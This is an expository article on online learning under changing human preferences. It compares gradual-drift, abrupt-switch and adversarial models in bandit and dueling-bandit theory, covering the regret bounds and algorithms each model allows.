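# Gradual, abrupt and adversarial models of changing human preferences, and what each lets a learning system guarantee

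## How a learning system is scored when preferences change

Online learning is the branch of machine learning that studies systems that make decisions one after another and learn a little from each outcome. Recommendation engines, search engines and personal assistants can all work this way, and they often have to learn what a particular person prefers. People's preferences change with the season, with age and after bad experiences, but classical theory treats them as fixed. Proving anything about a system that learns changing preferences requires an assumption about how they change. The three most common assumptions in the literature are that preferences drift gradually, that they stay the same between abrupt switches, and that they may change in any way at all.

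Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, describe an assistant, built on a large language model, that keeps a written memory of one user's preferences. On the first day, their imaginary user, Kate, tells it that her favourite drink is Coke. On the second day she is sleepy and the assistant brings Coke, but she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, in line with its memory, but she now prefers coffee. Kate may always have liked tea when sleepy, whereas the switch to coffee is a real change of taste. The assistant cannot tell these cases apart when it makes the mistake, because in both it chose confidently and was corrected.

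### Rounds, options and feedback

In the theory, each interaction is a round, numbered t, and the total number of rounds, T, is called the horizon. In every round the system picks from K options (drinks, films, draft answers) and receives a response.

Suppose a learning system offers one option and gets back a noisy rating of that option alone. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because a gambler who pulls one arm learns only what that machine paid. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) explain in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* that the gambler has to balance trying arms to learn about them against playing the arm that looks best so far. When preferences change, the system also has to balance remembering against forgetting, because old observations make its estimates less noisy but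 may reflect preferences that no longer hold.

Ratings are often unavailable. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the use of pairwise or "dueling" feedback instead, in which the system offers two options and observes only which one the person chooses. The system may also commit to an option by offering it as both choices, in which case the person is certain to get it and the system learns nothing from the round.

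In this setting, a preference matrix describes the person's preferences. It has a row and a column for each option, and its entry Pₜ(x, y) is the probability that the person prefers x to y in round t. Pₜ(y, x) is one minus Pₜ(x, y), and the entry for an option against itself is 1/2, so ten options leave 45 numbers to learn. Preferences change only when these probabilities change. Because each response is drawn at random according to them, one surprising choice is little evidence of a change.

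The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, cuts the 45 numbers down to ten. It gives each option x a hidden score s(x) and makes the chance of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(x) − s(y))))

A person is equally likely to choose either of two options with equal scores, but chooses an option with a lead of 1 about 73% of the time and one with a lead of 3 about 95% of the time. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons of their answers, starts from the assumption that choices depend on score differences in this way. Because each option has a single score, the model cannot represent someone who tends to choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and such cycles do occur in human preference data. Comparisons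 also cannot reveal a change that makes every option more appealing to a person by the same amount, since the differences between scores stay the same, though a rating might reveal it.

### Static, dynamic and sublinear regret

The usual score is regret, the amount by which a system did worse than some benchmark. For pairwise feedback, regret is computed from the margin gₜ(x, y) = Pₜ(x, y) − 1/2, where Pₜ(x, y) is the probability that the person chooses x over y at time t. The margin is zero when the person has no preference between x and y, and 1/2 when the person is certain to choose x. If the system offers aₜ and bₜ, its loss against a benchmark option m is the average of gₜ(m, aₜ) and gₜ(m, bₜ), so a good option cannot fully offset a bad one.

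Static regret compares the system with the single option that was best over the whole horizon:

Static regret = the largest value, over all fixed options m, of Σₜ ½ [gₜ(m, aₜ) + gₜ(m, bₜ)]

Dynamic regret lets the benchmark move. Writing mₜ for the option that is best in round t:

Dynamic regret = Σₜ ½ [gₜ(mₜ, aₜ) + gₜ(mₜ, bₜ)]

When the person gives ratings instead of choices, the loss is the benchmark's expected rating minus the expected rating of the option offered. Both scores also take the sequence of tables as given, so they don't cover cases where the system's own offers change the person's preferences.

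"Best in round t" needs a careful definition when preferences can be cyclic. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) assumes that every table contains a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others more than half the time. *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) does not need this assumption because it allows any moving benchmark, including whichever option would have done best against the pair on offer. The definitions agree when there are only two options.

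Some regret is unavoidable, since a system has to try options before it can learn which are best. Researchers therefore study how regret grows with the number of rounds, T. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) describes sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than T, as a common objective in work on preference feedback. For example, regret that grows like the square root of T might be 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million. The total has risen tenfold, but the average loss per round has fallen from 0.01 to 0.001. In the long run, a system with sublinear regret does as well, on average, as its benchmark. If regret grows linearly, the average shortfall per round never goes away.

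All of this leans heavily on the benchmark. Sublinear regret against a poor one is easy to get and worth little.

### A person who changes once

Kleine Buening and Saha give an example with two options, A and B. The person always prefers A to B in the first half of the rounds, and always prefers B to A in the second half. A system offers A paired with itself in every round.

The system's static regret is zero. It always offers A, so it loses nothing against A. Against B, it gains 1/2 in each of the first T/2 rounds and loses the same amount over the second half, with a difference of 1/2 left over if T is odd. By this measure, the system has no fault. Its dynamic regret, however, is T/4, because it loses nothing in the first half but offers the wrong option throughout the second, losing 1/2 per round.

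With 1,000 rounds, a few other ways of behaving compare as follows.

| What the system offers | Static regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|
| A twice, in every round | 0 | 250 |
| A and B together, in every round | 0 | 250 |
| A twice, then B twice from 20 rounds after the change | −240 | 10 |
| A twice, then B twice from the moment of the change | −250 | 0 |

The negative entries occur because a system that follows the person's changing preferences can beat every fixed option. Saha and Gupta note that static regret can fall below zero for this reason in their simulations, where preferences drift at random. A system with zero static regret can therefore still score 250 points below what was possible.

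In the third row, a system that offers A twice gets no evidence about B, so it could continue to the end without detecting a change in preference. To notice the change, it must sometimes offer A and B together, and it loses 1/4 in each such round while the person's preference is settled. Similarly, Liang and colleagues prove that if their assistant never takes in corrections after acting, its mistakes can grow in proportion to T even when the user's taste changes only a few times.

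Static regret is still a useful score alongside dynamic regret. In *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses*, Qian and Wei (2026) consider static regret natural when the world is mostly stable with a few corruptions, and dynamic regret natural when it really changes. They also observe that it may be impossible to tell from the data which case holds. For example, if a person drinks tea for years with ten short spells of coffee, the same record of choices fits both a stable taste with ten disturbances and a taste that changed twenty times.

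An algorithm built for static regret typically keeps its old data and explores little, which makes it robust to disturbances, while one built for dynamic regret discards old data and explores more. Qian and Wei found the first algorithm that is optimal by both scores at once. It works for single-option feedback and requires that the losses contain no noise, that their whole sequence is fixed in advance, and that the system knows how many times they change. They also prove that no algorithm can be optimal by both scores if the sequence can react to what the system does.

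### Why change needs a limit

When the person's preferences change as much as possible, a fair coin flipped before each round decides whether the person is certain to prefer A or certain to prefer B, and the system must make its offer without seeing the result.

If the system offers the same option twice, it is right half the time and loses 1/2 the other half of the time, for an average loss of 1/4. If it offers A and B together, one of them is wrong however the coin lands, and it loses exactly 1/4. Past responses don't help, because the next toss is independent of them. Every system therefore has an expected dynamic regret of T/4. Since this is an average over all sequences of tosses, every system has a regret of at least T/4 on some sequence. No system can therefore guarantee sublinear dynamic regret on every possible sequence of preferences.

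Kleine Buening and Saha argue for the same conclusion with an opponent who picks the table after seeing the offer. They put the loss at 1/2 or more per round, but by their own formula this holds only when the system offers the same option twice. When it offers one of each, the loss is 1/4, so regret is linear in both cases. Besbes and colleagues give a more general version for ratings. They divide the horizon into batches and, at the start of each, randomly choose one option to be slightly better than the rest, so what a system learns in one batch is no help in the next. They show that regret must be linear whenever the total movement in expected ratings is allowed to grow in proportion to T.

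An example in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) raises a serious objection to reading the T/4 as a failure of the system. One option pays off 80% of the time, while the other's chance of paying off is set to either 0 or 1 in every round, with equal probability. An oracle that knew the current chances would collect 0.9 per round on average. The best any real agent can do is stick with the first option and collect 0.8, so even the best possible agent has a dynamic regret of 0.1T. The agent also cannot distinguish the second option from one whose chance of paying off is always 50%.

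The same goes for the coin-flip person, whose firm preference flips at random every round. Someone who is permanently indifferent and picks at random produces exactly the same choices. For the indifferent person, the table is 1/2 everywhere, every offer is equally good, and dynamic regret is zero. The T/4 regret therefore comes from describing the coin-flip person's preferences as firm. There may be a fact about what the person wants at each moment, and a system that misses it may serve them badly, but no record of choices could show this.

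Liu and colleagues also criticize fixed benchmarks. If the second option's chance jumps only very rarely, a good agent can learn which state the option is in and choose accordingly, collecting nearly 0.9 per round. The fixed benchmark they examine, which is similar to the one in static regret, is still 0.8. An agent could therefore show no regret while collecting well below what is achievable.

These objections bear on how to read a regret figure, and they leave the impossibility argument standing. In the coin-flip world the table jumps from one extreme to the other in about half of all rounds, so both the total movement and the number of changes come to roughly T/2. Each suggests a way out:

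- Limit the total amount by which preferences may move over the horizon, in however many steps.
- Limit the number of times they may change, however large each change is.
- Leave change unrestricted and give up the moving benchmark, asking only for sublinear static regret.

*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives up the moving benchmark when it makes no assumption about where rewards come from. Saha and Gupta call competing with a fixed option an "interesting but modest goal". In the coin-flip world, for example, a system that always offers A has an expected static regret of about 20 over 10,000 rounds, but an expected dynamic regret of 2,500.

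A model of change can thus be judged by how well it describes people or by what it allows a system to guarantee. Besbes and colleagues say they want both, a model general enough to capture real phenomena and still mathematically tractable, but the two aims can conflict. The strongest guarantees come from assuming that preferences never change, which is false of nearly everyone over any long period. Assuming that they may change in any way fits everyone, but then no system can be guaranteed to keep up. The example of the assistant that brings Kate her drinks falls between these extremes. If her taste changes only a few times, and she corrects the assistant after each error, then it makes at most one mistake per change on clear requests. That is an excellent guarantee, but the proof does not show whether anyone's tastes behave like that.

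## Gradual change: limits on total movement, speed and roughness

Assuming a limit on how much preferences move is one way to exclude people like the coin-flip person, whom no system can keep up with. Researchers use at least three versions of this assumption, which rule out quite different people, but they use words like "drifting" or "slowly varying" for all of these versions.

### Total movement

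Besbes and colleagues limit the total. In terms of the preference matrix Pₜ, the total variation is

V = Σₜ max |Pₜ₊₁(x, y) − Pₜ(x, y)|

where the maximum runs over all pairs of options x and y. A variation budget is an assumed cap on this sum, and the letter V usually stands for the cap too. For ratings, the expected rating of each option takes the place of the probabilities. Only the largest change in each round counts, but movement back and forth counts every time. If a person's probability of choosing tea over lemonade rises from 0.2 to 0.8 every winter and falls back every summer, they use up 1.2 of the budget each year and end where they started.

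This definition doesn't require change to be smooth. A rise from 0.2 to 0.8 uses 0.6 of the budget whether it takes ten years or one night, and Besbes and colleagues intend the budget to cover sudden shocks as well as continuous change. They simulated two options whose payoffs vary like sine waves, once with the swings spread over the whole horizon and once with the same swings squeezed into the first third. Both cases have a budget of 3, so the same guarantee covers both. Bounds in V hold equally for people whose preferences change abruptly, though they are often cited as results about gradual change.

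### Speed

*Contextual Bandits with Similarity Information* (Slivkins, 2009) limits how far each option's expected payoff may move in a single round. *On Slowly-varying Non-stationary Bandits* (Krishnamurthy and Gopalan, 2021) calls this limit δ. A small δ rules out abrupt changes. A person whose preferences stay within the limit for T rounds also stays within a variation budget of δT, but a small variation budget can still allow a single jump larger than δ.

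A fixed speed limit does not guarantee sublinear regret. In an example like those Slivkins gives, a coin flip before each round decides which of two options is worth 1/2 + δ and which is worth 1/2. No payoff moves by more than δ, yet every system loses δ/2 per round on average. Slivkins therefore bounds the long-run average loss per round. For K options, the bound is of order (Kδ)^(1/3), leaving out a logarithmic factor. Because of the cube root, if a person's tastes drift a thousand times more slowly, the bound falls only tenfold.

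Wei and Srivastava (2018), in *On Abruptly-Changing and Slowly-Varying Multiarmed Bandit Problems*, get sublinear regret by assuming that the cap shrinks as the horizon T grows, in proportion to T^(−κ) for some positive κ. For a person, this makes sense if a larger T means more interactions in the same stretch of life, since someone who talks to an assistant fifty times a day changes less between conversations than someone who talks to it once a week. It makes much less sense if a larger T means more years, because a person's speed of change doesn't depend on how long a system will observe them. If a person keeps changing at the same pace for life, their total variation grows in proportion to T, and worst-case regret is linear.

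### Roughness

The remaining assumption concerns the shape of the path. Rescale the horizon so that time runs from 0 to 1, and draw a person's liking for an option as a curve f. For an exponent β of at most 1, the curve is Hölder smooth with coefficient λ if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ λ |x − x′|^β

for all times x and x′. At β = 1 this is a speed limit again, with δ = λ/T. For β above 1 and up to 2, the slope of the curve has to satisfy the same inequality with β − 1 in place of β, and for still larger exponents the condition moves on to higher derivatives. So β = 2 limits how quickly the speed itself can change.

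Jia, Xie and colleagues illustrate the difference in *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) with the curve |x − 1/2|, which falls steadily until the midpoint and then rises at the same speed. It satisfies the condition for β = 1 but fails it for β = 2 because of the corner. They also observe that assuming continuity alone brings no gain over a variation budget. A continuous curve can still contain a ramp steep enough to be as bad as a jump.

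### How much of the past to keep

Suppose a system estimates what a person likes from the last w rounds. If it divides those rounds evenly among K options, it has w/K observations of each, and the sampling error in each estimate is about √(K/w). The person's preferences have also moved in the meantime. They have V to spend over T rounds, so a typical window of w rounds contains movement of about wV/T, and the estimates may be out of date by that much. Lengthening the window trades the first error for the second, and up to a constant the best choice makes them equal:

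√(K/w) = wV/T, so w = K^(1/3) (T/V)^(2/3)

Each error is then (KV/T)^(1/3). A system that loses about this much in each of T rounds has

dynamic regret of order (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3)

With eight options, a million rounds and a budget of 1, the window is 20,000 rounds, both errors are 0.02, and regret is around 20,000. If the budget is 8 instead, the window shrinks to 5,000 rounds and regret doubles.

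This argument leaves out the loss from dividing rounds evenly among the options, which spends most of them on options the system should already know to be bad. Besbes and colleagues avoid this with an older algorithm called Exp3, which keeps a weight for each option and mostly offers options in proportion to their weights, with a small extra chance for every option. When an option does well, its weight rises, and it rises by more if the option was unlikely to be offered. Over w rounds, the static regret of Exp3 is about √(Kw), or √(K/w) per round, even if an opponent picks the payoffs. Besbes and colleagues reset all the weights every w rounds. Between resets, the best fixed option trails the current best option in any round by at most twice the movement in that stretch. Adding the two losses proves the same balance as before, with an extra factor of only (log K)^(1/3).

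Their lower bound has the same form, so no algorithm can improve on the rate by more than that factor. The proof uses the batches described earlier, in each of which one randomly chosen option is slightly better than the rest. If a batch lasts w rounds and the advantage is about √(K/w), one batch provides too little data to identify the better option reliably. With two options, a budget of 1 and a million rounds, the advantage is about 0.013 and the better option may change about 80 times. For a given budget, then, the hardest people to follow are those who keep shifting mildly between options they like almost equally, although each mistake only gives them an option they like slightly less.

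In simulations with a fixed budget and horizons T of up to 40,000 rounds, Besbes and colleagues found that regret grew like T^0.70, close to the predicted exponent of 2/3. When they let the budget grow like the square root of T, the exponent was 0.92, somewhat above the formula's 0.83. Saha and Gupta prove a guarantee of the same form for pairwise choices.

This guarantee holds, but for a single person it becomes useful only after many rounds. If preferences never changed, regret of order √T would be possible. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, but few people will interact with one system a million times. With eight options, a budget of 1 and a thousand rounds, the window is 200 rounds and each error is 0.2, on a scale where the worst possible loss per round is 1.

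Some of the regret caused by change comes from noise in the ratings. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, worked out how the lowest achievable regret depends on both the noise and the budget V. If ratings contain no noise and V is at least 1, the regret caused by change falls from (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3) to √(KVT), or from 20,000 to about 2,800 in the example with eight options and a million rounds. It cannot fall further, because an option that the system has stopped offering can improve without changing the ratings of the others, so the system has to try it again to find out.

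When the budget V is small, the system can permanently drop some options. Suppose it has tried every option once, without noise. An option that scored more than 2V below the leader can never become the best, since it can rise by at most V while the leader falls by at most V. A system that does not know V cannot rule out options this way. Zhang shows that, even with noise-free ratings, a single policy used for every possible budget can do worse than a policy designed for the true budget by a factor of at least order (T/K)^(1/4).

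### Windows, discounts and restarts

One way to build forgetting into a system is a sliding window, which Wei and Srivastava use. Their algorithm averages only the recent ratings of each option, adds a bonus that is larger for options with fewer recent ratings, and offers the option with the highest total. If the system stops offering an option, its ratings drop out of the window, its bonus rises, and the system tries it again. The window lengthens as the rounds go on, so the designer does not need to know the horizon in advance.

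Discounting gradually reduces the weight of old observations instead of dropping them at a cutoff. Qi, Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, multiply the weight of every old observation by a factor γ, slightly below 1, in each round. With γ = 0.99, a rating from 100 rounds ago counts 37% as much as a new one. The weights sum to at most 100, so the system has an effective memory of about 1/(1 − γ) rounds. While an option isn't offered, its discounted average stays the same but the weight behind it shrinks. The algorithm draws a random value for each option from a bell curve around its average and offers the option with the highest draw. The curve widens as the weight shrinks, so an option that hasn't been offered for a while is eventually offered again.

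Restarts, which Slivkins and Besbes et al. both use, are the easiest method to analyse but probably the most annoying for users. After a restart, the system asks about things the person made clear the day before.

A known speed limit lets a learning system safely ignore the worse option for a while, which a variation budget does not. Krishnamurthy and Gopalan's algorithm, SnoozeIt, alternates between two options until one is clearly ahead. It then calculates how long the other would need to catch up and ignores it for that long. If one option leads by 0.4 and neither can move by more than 0.001 per round, the lead is safe for at least 200 rounds. Under a variation budget of 1, the lead could vanish in the next round.

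Each of these methods needs a setting that depends on how fast the person changes, which is usually unknown. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2018) addresses this with a second bandit algorithm that treats window lengths as its options and learns which works best. In simulations with an unknown budget that grew like the cube root of T, its regret was much smaller than that of a plain sliding window. The method in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (Komiyama, Fouché and Honda, 2021) sets the window by comparing the older and newer parts of its record and discarding the older part when their averages differ by more than chance would explain. It does not need the speed of drift as an input, but its guarantee covers only changes that affect all options together. If someone comes to like an option the system never offers,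 the record contains no data that could reveal the change.

### What a smoother path buys

Ruling out jumps does not make a person easier to follow in the worst case. Krishnamurthy and Gopalan prove that with a speed limit of δ, every system has regret of order Tδ^(1/3) on some sequence, which matches the formula for a variation budget when V = δT. The jumps in the hard case are so small that an opponent can replace each one with a gradual change across the whole batch. The change needed is about V/T per round, which is δ, so the speed limit does not rule it out.

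Limiting changes of speed does help. Over w rounds, a curve with exponent β and coefficient λ can rise and fall back by only about λ(w/T)^β. For a window much shorter than the horizon, this bump is far smaller at β = 2 than at β = 1, so the opponent has to take longer over each deception and the system has more time to see through it. Setting the size of the bump equal to the sampling error √(K/w) and solving for w gives regret of order

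T^((β+1)/(2β+1)) · λ^(1/(2β+1)) · K^(β/(2β+1))

Jia and colleagues were the first to show such a gain, with a restarting policy that achieves T^(3/5) for two options and β = 2. Suk (2024) proved in *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* that the formula is right for every positive β, with a lower bound and an algorithm that matches it up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on β. The rates compare as follows, with λ set to 1 and K and constants left out.

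| What has a limit | β | Growth of regret | Over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughness of a path that may be steeper than any speed limit | 1/2 | T^(3/4) | 31,600 |
| Speed | 1 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Change of speed | 2 | T^(3/5) | 4,000 |
| The next derivative | 3 | T^(4/7) | 2,700 |
| No change allowed | – | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |

Suk's algorithm works without being given β or λ. This is surprising, because earlier methods for smooth change all relied on a bound on how stale their estimates might be, and statisticians have known since the 1990s that such bounds cannot adapt to unknown smoothness. The algorithm, which Suk and Kpotufe designed to detect when no option is safe to keep offering, avoids this problem by scheduling fresh trials at random times. Suk also applies the smoothness condition only to the gap between each option and the current best, so a good mood that makes someone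 rate everything higher for a week does not count as change.

All these figures are for the worst path that the assumption allows, and ordinary drift may cause much less loss. Slivkins considers payoffs that take a random step of δ up or down each round. The average loss is then of order Kδ, up to logarithms, instead of (Kδ)^(1/3). Random steps mostly cancel out, so over w rounds a payoff moves about δ√w rather than δw. The payoffs also wander over the whole range, so two options are rarely close enough to confuse. Whether a person's tastes drift at random or in one direction therefore matters at least as much as how fast they change.

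### Every finite record fits a smooth curve

Suk points out an apparent paradox. A person's record has finitely many rounds, and a smooth curve, such as a polynomial of high enough degree, passes through any finite set of points. So every person fits the smooth model with any exponent β, even one whose preferences flip at random every round. As β grows, the rate in the formula approaches √(KT), the rate for people who never change. This seems to imply that everyone is easy to track, which is impossible.

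Suk answers that the proven bound also contains a factor of √(β + 1), which grows without limit as β does, so taking β to infinity makes the bound useless. A second reason, which also applies at ordinary values of β, is that the bound grows with λ, and a curve that has to pass through abrupt jumps needs a very large λ. Take someone who alternates every round between certainly preferring tea and certainly preferring coffee. In rescaled time, neighbouring rounds are 1/T apart, so the curve must climb from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1/T, and its slope has to reach T. At β = 1, that makes λ at least T, and the regret bound is T^(2/3) · T^(1/3), which is T. At β = 2, the slope has to swing from T to −T within about 1/T, so λ is of order T². The regret bound is then T^(3/5) · T^(2/5), which is T again, because the larger λ cancels the gain from the smaller exponent on T.

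A record of choices can therefore give evidence about how large λ has to be, but it cannot show that a person's preferences are "not smooth". A claim that somebody changes smoothly has content only if it includes a number for λ.

### Slow for years, then overnight

Consider someone who chooses between a meat dish and a vegetarian dish every day for ten years, or 3,650 rounds. Over the first nine years, the probability that they choose meat gradually falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Then they visit a slaughterhouse, and from the next day on it is 0.05.

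In the slow years, the probability moves by about 0.00006 a day. A speed limit has to hold on all 3,650 days, including the day of the conversion, so δ must be at least 0.65, roughly ten thousand times higher. The bound Tδ^(1/3) is then 87% of the number of rounds, which is too weak to be useful. Requiring β = 2 doesn't help either, because that day's sudden drop pushes λ into the millions.

The variation budget works much better here. The slow decline uses 0.2 and the conversion uses 0.65, for a total of 0.85. The formula gives regret of about 280 over the ten years, or 0.08 per round, the same as for a person whose preferences changed by the same total at an even pace.

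Under that guarantee, the system can still behave in ways the person would find outrageous. The recommended window for this budget is about 330 days. Even if the system saw a fresh choice between the two dishes every day, the average over the window would take more than three months after the conversion to fall below one half, and until then the system would keep recommending meat to a vegetarian. A 30-day window would catch up in about ten days and would do little harm in the earlier years, because this person's preference was strong then too. But for someone who prefers meat only 55% of the time, a 30-day window would make the system recommend the wrong dish on nearly 30% of days. The system cannot tell from the budget which of these people it is dealing with, so the formula has to allow for the harder case.

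A system that watched for sudden breaks could do better on the day of the conversion, but counting breaks works badly for the other nine years. *Hedging the Drift* (2019) notes that a model that limits the number of changes counts even a tiny change as a full switch. By that count, this person changed more than 3,000 times before the visit to the slaughterhouse.

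## Abrupt switches between stable periods, and which switches matter

Counting changes works better for people whose tastes stay stable between switches. The visitor to the slaughterhouse would be one of them if there had been no drift in the previous nine years, because the record would then show two stable habits and one switch.

### What each stable period costs

In the piecewise-stationary model, the preference matrix Pₜ stays constant between abrupt switches. The switches can be of any size, and the system is not told when they occur. Saha and Gupta define the number of switches, S, as the number of rounds in which Pₜ differs from Pₜ₋₁.

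Suppose that somebody tells the system about every switch as it happens. The system can then discard its records and learn the new preferences from scratch. Over a stable period of n rounds, a good algorithm has regret of about √(Kn), whether it receives ratings or pairwise choices. S switches make S + 1 periods, but the usual formula ignores the extra one. If each period lasts T/S rounds,

dynamic regret is of order S · √(K · T/S) = √(SKT)

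Periods of equal length are the worst case. The square root grows more slowly as n increases, so one long period and one short one give a smaller total than two of medium length.

With ten switches, eight options and a million rounds, the formula gives regret of about 8,900. If each switch moves some probability by 0.5, the total variation is 5, and the variation-budget formula gives about 34,000. If every switch has size d, counting switches gives the lower figure when stable periods last longer than K/d² rounds, or 32 here. A system that spreads its offers evenly needs roughly that many rounds to detect a difference of size d despite the noise. The switching model therefore helps with people whose preferences stay stable long enough for a system to learn them. For the slaughterhouse visitor without the drift, it gives regret of about 110 over ten years, compared with 260 from the variation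 budget.

Saha and Gupta prove that no algorithm can improve on the order √(SKT) for pairwise choices. Their hard case is like the one for a variation budget, with a new, slightly better option chosen at random for each stable period.

The formula is sublinear only if switches become rarer as the horizon grows. If a person keeps switching at a steady rate of r per round, S grows in proportion to T, and so does worst-case regret. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) bounds the average loss per round in this case by a constant times √(r log(1/r)). This bound is small for someone who rarely switches, but it does not shrink as the system observes them for longer.

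### Noticing a switch

Nobody announces real switches, so a system can either forget continuously or watch for breaks. Garivier and Moulines analyse the sliding window, which forgets continuously by using only the last w rounds. After each switch, old observations may take up to w rounds to leave the window, so S switches can affect about Sw rounds in total. The system must also retry inferior options about log w times per window, or about (T/w) log w times over T rounds, so a shorter window means more retries. The losses from these two sources balance when w is about √(T log T / S), and regret is then of order √(ST log T) if the gaps between options are not tiny. For ten switches in a million rounds, the window is around 1,200 rounds.

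A system can keep a much longer memory during stable periods if it tests for abrupt changes and restarts when recent answers differ too much from older ones. An average of n answers has a sampling error of about 1/√n, so a change of 0.5 in one pair shows up after a handful of answers about that pair, but a change of 0.05 takes about 400. A more sensitive test could react sooner but would give more false alarms. A test that gives one false alarm every hundred days would cause 36 needless restarts in ten years. Keeping false alarms rare over a long horizon requires a higher threshold, which delays detection.

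The delay is tolerable because small switches cause little loss per round. If a test with enough data misses a switch for n rounds, the switch is probably no larger than about √(K/n). The loss over those rounds is then about √(Kn), the same as the loss from learning the new period from scratch.

This reasoning fails if the system has stopped offering the option that changed. *Fast Change Identification in Multi-Play Bandits and its Applications in Wireless Networks* (2022) describes a safeguard for systems that know how many changes to expect. The system keeps trying each inferior option at a rate inversely proportional to the gap between that option and the best one. The right rate is hard to set without knowing how many changes to expect.

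### Why logarithmic regret is out of reach

If preferences never change and one option is clearly best, a system can keep its regret over T rounds growing only like log T. It does this by trying each inferior option only about log T times, ignoring constants, which is about 14 times in a million rounds. Garivier and Moulines prove that a system that explores this little cannot keep regret low when preferences can switch.

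Suppose the system serves someone with fixed tastes and tries their least favourite option n times in T rounds. Divide the horizon into about n equal stretches. In at least one stretch, the system tries this option about once or not at all. Now take a second person with the same tastes, except that the neglected option is the best one during that stretch. The system gets at most about one answer that could reveal the difference, so it behaves as it did with the first person and loses in nearly all of the T/n rounds. With 14 trials, the stretch is about 70,000 rounds long. The general result is

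(regret if nothing changes) × (regret if a rejected option has one good spell) ≥ C · T

where C depends on how far apart the options are. A system with regret of order log T for the first person therefore has regret of at least order T/log T for the second. To keep both low, it has to accept about √T for each, which means trying the rejected option about √T times.

For the person who chooses dinner every day for ten years, √T is about 60. The system would offer meat to a settled vegetarian about once every two months, in case they had gone back to eating it. Sixty wrong offers add little to total regret, but they may bother the vegetarian more than that measure reflects.

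Garivier and Moulines show the problem in a simulation with three options that pay off 50%, 30% and 40% of the time. The third jumps to 90% in round 3,000 and falls back to 40% in round 5,000. A standard algorithm that weights all past ratings equally detected the jump quickly, because it had few old ratings of the third option. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to the first option. By then it had close to 2,000 ratings of the third option averaging 0.9, and it would need about 8,000 more at 0.4 to bring the average down to 0.5. Sliding-window and discounted versions of the algorithm recovered much faster.

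### Learning without knowing the number of switches

Saha and Gupta's algorithm for pairwise choices runs two copies of Exp3 against each other, and each copy picks one of the two options. To cope with switches, it gives every option a small share of the total weight after each round, so that an option with a long losing record can recover when tastes change. The best learning rate, which controls how strongly each answer affects the weights, grows like √S. If the designer knows S, regret is of order √(SKT), up to logarithms. If the designer sets the rate without knowing S, the guarantee weakens to S√(KT). With ten options (K), 25 switches (S) and a million rounds (T), these expressions come to about 16,000 and 79,000.

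A second bandit algorithm could choose the learning rate, as Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu proposed for window lengths. According to *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2021), this approach had given the best earlier guarantee for ratings when the number of times the best option changes is unknown, but it adds a term of order T^(3/4), or about 32,000 for T = 1 million rounds.

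Auer, Gajane and Ortner removed the need to know S with an algorithm, ADSWITCH, that keeps checking all the options, including those it has rejected. In *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021), Wei and Luo credit them with the first near-optimal dynamic regret without prior knowledge of the amount of change. Wei and Luo then generalized the idea in MASTER, a procedure that wraps around an algorithm designed for stable conditions so that it can handle change.

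Kleine Buening and Saha's ANACONDA algorithm does the same for pairwise choices by scheduling fresh exploration at random times.

1. At the start of an episode, the system puts all K options on a list of good options and makes all of them active.
2. In each round, it draws two active options at random, offers them and records the choice.
3. It drops an option if any single rival has beaten it by too wide a total margin over any past stretch of the episode. For a stretch of n rounds, the threshold is about K√n, times a logarithm.
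4. At random moments it starts a replay, in which every option becomes active again for a set number of rounds. The possible lengths are 2, 4, 8 and so on. A replay of length m starts in a given round with probability 1/√(ms), where s is the number of rounds since the episode began.
5. If an option does badly enough in a replay, the system also strikes it off the list of good options. When the replay ends, the earlier set of active options returns without it.
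6. When the list is empty, the system forgets everything and starts a new episode.

Suppose the system has dropped coffee and offers only tea, and the person then switches to preferring coffee. In the next replay that is long enough, coffee beats tea, so the system removes tea from its list. This leaves the list empty, which makes the system restart.

Starting a replay of length m with probability 1/√(ms) balances the regret from noticing a change late against the regret from the replays themselves. Leaving out K and logarithms, a replay of length m can detect a margin of about 1/√m. Ten thousand rounds into an episode (s = 10,000), replays of length 16 begin about once in 400 rounds and can detect a margin of 0.25, so a change of that size adds about 400 × 0.25 = 100 to the regret before the system notices it. Replays of length 256 begin about once in 1,600 rounds and can detect a margin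 of 0.0625, so a change of that size also adds about 100. The regret from late detection is therefore about √s whatever the size of the change. Each replay of length m adds about √m, because the system drops bad options as it goes, and about 2√(T/m) of them occur in T rounds. Each length therefore adds about 2√T in total, and there are only about 20 lengths for a horizon of a million rounds.

Kleine Buening and Saha prove that ANACONDA's regret is of order K√(ST), up to logarithmic factors, even though the algorithm does not know S. The factor is K instead of √K because the algorithm estimates every pair of options separately. The guarantee assumes that the sequence of preferences does not depend on what the system does.

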